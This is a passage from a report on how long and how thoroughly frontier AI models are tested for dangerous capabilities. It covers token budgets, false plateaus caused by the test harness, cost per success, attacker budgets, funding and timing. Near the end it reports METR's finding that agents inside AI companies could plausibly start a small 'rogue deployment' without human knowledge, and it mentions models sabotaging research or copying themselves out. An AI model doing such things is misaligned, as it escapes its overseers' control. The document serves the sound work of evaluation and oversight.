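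The number of repeats needs its own stopping rule. AISI's free tool optstop ends sampling when the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, AISI found that it cut the number of planned runs by between 57 and 97 percent without affecting the scores. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, because one rare success may be what a danger test is meant to find. But optstop doesn't set the length of each run, so an evaluator could get a very precise score at a token limit that is far too low.

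### How a poor harness creates a false plateau

A curve can also flatten because the harness stops the model from using more compute. Suppose a harness allows 300 turns and the model uses about 60,000 tokens per turn. Every run ends by about 18 million tokens, so raising the token limit from 20 million to 40 million has no effect. An evaluator applying the plateau rule would wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit, when the harness's turn limit caused the plateau.

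A harness that keeps deleting the model's notes has a similar effect, and so do faults outside the harness. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* says that agent tests rely on many pieces of software, which creates many opportunities for bugs. Brundage and colleagues describe API bugs that appear only after hours of running, and servers that time out on very large, slow models. Long runs are the most likely to hit such faults, so the curve flattens where the evaluator is looking for a plateau.

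Evaluators should therefore check how the failed runs ended. McFadyen and colleagues recorded whether each run ended because the model kept repeating an answer or ran out of tokens, and they reran any that hit a 90-minute timeout on a single reply. If most failures ended at a turn limit or in a crash, the flat curve is weak evidence that the model has reached its limit. Evaluators can also change the harness and rerun a sample of failures. If several now succeed, the model had not reached its limit.

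### What each success costs

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI explains that this cost should be high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then fall, and eventually rise again as extra tokens go to runs that would fail anyway. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget where cost per success is lowest.

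For example, suppose Model A's tokens cost $1 per million and each run stops when it succeeds or uses up its token budget. Suppose also that the first 18 successes take an average of 5 million tokens each, the next 6 average 15 million and the last 6 average 30 million, with only one success taking 2 million or fewer.

| Token limit | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
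| 2 million | 1 | $199 | $199 |
| 10 million | 18 | $910 | $51 |
| 20 million | 24 | $1,700 | $71 |
| 40 million | 30 | $3,160 | $105 |

The cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens, but the model is still improving at 40 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would miss 12 of the 30 successes. Cost per success is therefore useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but not for deciding when to stop looking for new abilities. A criminal who wants to break into as many companies as possible would probably give up on each attempt after 10 million tokens, while one targeting a particular company might pay for 40 million.

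The measure also lets evaluators compare a model with a person. METR (2026) points out that this comparison requires a common unit, such as dollars. A cost of $105 per break-in is worrying if a human specialist would charge $5,000.

If no attempt succeeds, the evaluator can calculate only a minimum cost per success. After 100 failures at $40 each, the true success rate could still be 3 percent, so a success could cost as little as about $1,350.

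### What an attacker could spend

McFadyen and colleagues recommend choosing test conditions to suit the kind of actor the evaluator is worried about. Results at small budgets show what people with few resources could do, and those at large budgets show what well-funded groups could do.

Suppose an evaluator worries about a novice with $200 and a criminal group with $20,000. At $1 per million tokens, the novice can afford 5 attempts of 40 million tokens and the group can afford 500. If the model succeeds at a task in 30 percent of attempts, even the novice has an 83 percent chance of at least one success. Matching the group's budget on every task in a suite of 78 would cost $1.56 million, but doing so on only the three most dangerous tasks would cost $60,000. An attacker can spend everything on one target, so it makes sense for evaluators to concentrate their largest budgets on the most dangerous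 tasks.

Attackers' budgets are hard to estimate. Some attackers don't pay for their tokens. Whoever stole METR's API key used about $600,000 worth. Prices also fall, and AISI warns that abilities too expensive to use today may become affordable later. If the price of tokens halved every six months, $20,000 would buy four times as many a year after the release. An evaluator would therefore have to plan for what attackers could afford for as long as people can use the model.

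### How much engineering is enough

A definition of sufficient effort also has to cover engineering, for example by requiring 80 hours of work by people who have built agent harnesses before. Hours are easy to count, but some engineers may find much more than others in the same time.

Adding a condition about the result would help. Evaluators could continue until two rounds of repairs in a row bring no clear gain and fewer than 10 percent of the remaining failures are spurious. To check the share of spurious failures, they could read 30 randomly chosen failures. If none is spurious, they can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below 10 percent. At 15 minutes per transcript, this takes about a working day. METR's test of o1 would have fallen far short of the 10 percent threshold, since METR estimated that around 70 percent of the remaining failures were spurious.

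Even then, the engineers may simply have run out of ideas. A second team, or advice from the developer, would be a useful check.

### Publishing the limits with the scores

Evaluators can publish their limits even if nobody agrees on a minimum. AISI wants them to report limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. McFadyen and colleagues want scores reported over a range of budgets, and models from different generations compared at the same budgets.

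Published guidance has begun to recommend reporting similar information. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends recording the model version, the provider and all settings, including those evaluators tried and rejected, and reporting a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. Its glossary describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators who preregister plan and approve their experiments, and draft the report, before they start setting up the model. Preregistration makes it harder to lower the standard quietly when time runs out.

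The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, has drafted guidance, NIST AI 800-2. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. One response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, praises the draft for covering limits on agents' tokens, time and cost, as well as the conditions for ending open-ended tasks.

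A useful report on Model A might state that it solved 30 percent of the tasks with 40 million tokens per attempt, that the score was still rising by 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and that engineers spent 60 hours on the harness during nine business days of access. Most of this would take almost no work to produce, because the testing software already records it. The greater obstacle is that a developer may want to keep the amount of access it gave confidential.

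### Objections to asking for more

Longer tests can delay a release, which costs the developer money and keeps a better product from its users. Brundage and colleagues reply that certification takes months in aviation, nuclear safety and even some lower-risk consumer products, while AI evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks. They think limits on time and resources may be the most significant barrier to rigorous testing. But the comparison is imperfect, because an airliner stays in service for decades and an AI model may have a successor within weeks. A better reply is that a rule based on evidence doesn't always require a long test. Evaluators might need only a few days if a model's scores level off early and they already trust the harness.

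Someone also has to pay for the testing, most obviously the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations that assess AI are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. An evaluator that competes for developers' business may go easy on them to be hired again, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. In other fields, auditors limit how much of their income comes from one client, often to 10 or 15 percent. That would be hard in frontier AI, since an evaluator with four equal clients would get 25 percent of its income from each.

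Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to fund the work:

- Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk.
- A regulator could collect money from developers and choose the evaluators itself.
- Companies that use AI in high-stakes work could contribute.
- An industry body could charge all developers a levy.

A 0.1 percent levy on a developer's annual revenue of $10 billion would raise $10 million a year, enough to pay for at least 16 audits at the lowest of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. They don't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence about which works best, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

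Philanthropy can pay for a lot. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, though this also has to cover its research. But money doesn't immediately produce experienced staff. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety. Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough.

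A long testing window also makes the model more likely to change before the tests are finished. The developer could keep one checkpoint available for the slow tests while it continues training. The evaluator could then repeat a sample of the tests on the final version. With 100 attempts on each version and a success rate around 30 percent, the evaluator could confidently detect only a change of about 13 points or more. Brundage and colleagues suggest that findings should come with conditions, such as a particular model version, and lapse when something important changes.

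Developers may train for any test that affects a release. A standard for effort can be gamed too. If a test counts as finished once the score levels off, using a poor harness is an easy way to finish early. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, and companies to promise not to keep test questions or train on them without permission. NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). The programme begins with image analysis, so it will not yet help with tests for dangerous capabilities.

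### Testing that doesn't depend on a launch

METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before a model is in wide internal use, rather than concentrate on the launch. Testing before sale makes sense for a car or a toy, which mainly endangers the people who buy it, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model itself could sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. A longer testing window just before the launch would not prevent these harms if staff had already been using the model for months. METR still considers pre-deployment testing likely necessary.

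Regular assessments of a whole company are one way to define a sufficient testing effort. METR's pilot with four developers in early 2026 concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR credits the breadth and depth of the work for a conclusion that did not need the caveats of earlier projects, and describes periodic assessments as "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its launch. METR has since published an assessment, dated October 2026, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

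However, developers can release models between scheduled rounds of testing. METR's two rounds in 2026 ran from February to March and from August to October, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came out in between. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to monitor constantly for changes in how a model behaves. A launch test could then be shorter, because it would mainly check whether the new model was still within the limits assumed in the last full assessment.

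Evaluators can also continue testing after the launch, when many more people can take part. METR, for example, occasionally tests public models without the developer's involvement. With no deadline, evaluators have time to run expensive tests until the score levels off, but attackers also have access to the model by then.

Staged release is a compromise in which the developer first gives the model to a small group of trusted users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and releases it more widely if further tests go well. Evaluators might have 5 business days before the first stage and 15 more before the general release. If they found a serious problem on the eighteenth day, the developer would have to withdraw the model from a few dozen organisations instead of millions of people. Staged release works only while the model stays on computers that the developer controls.
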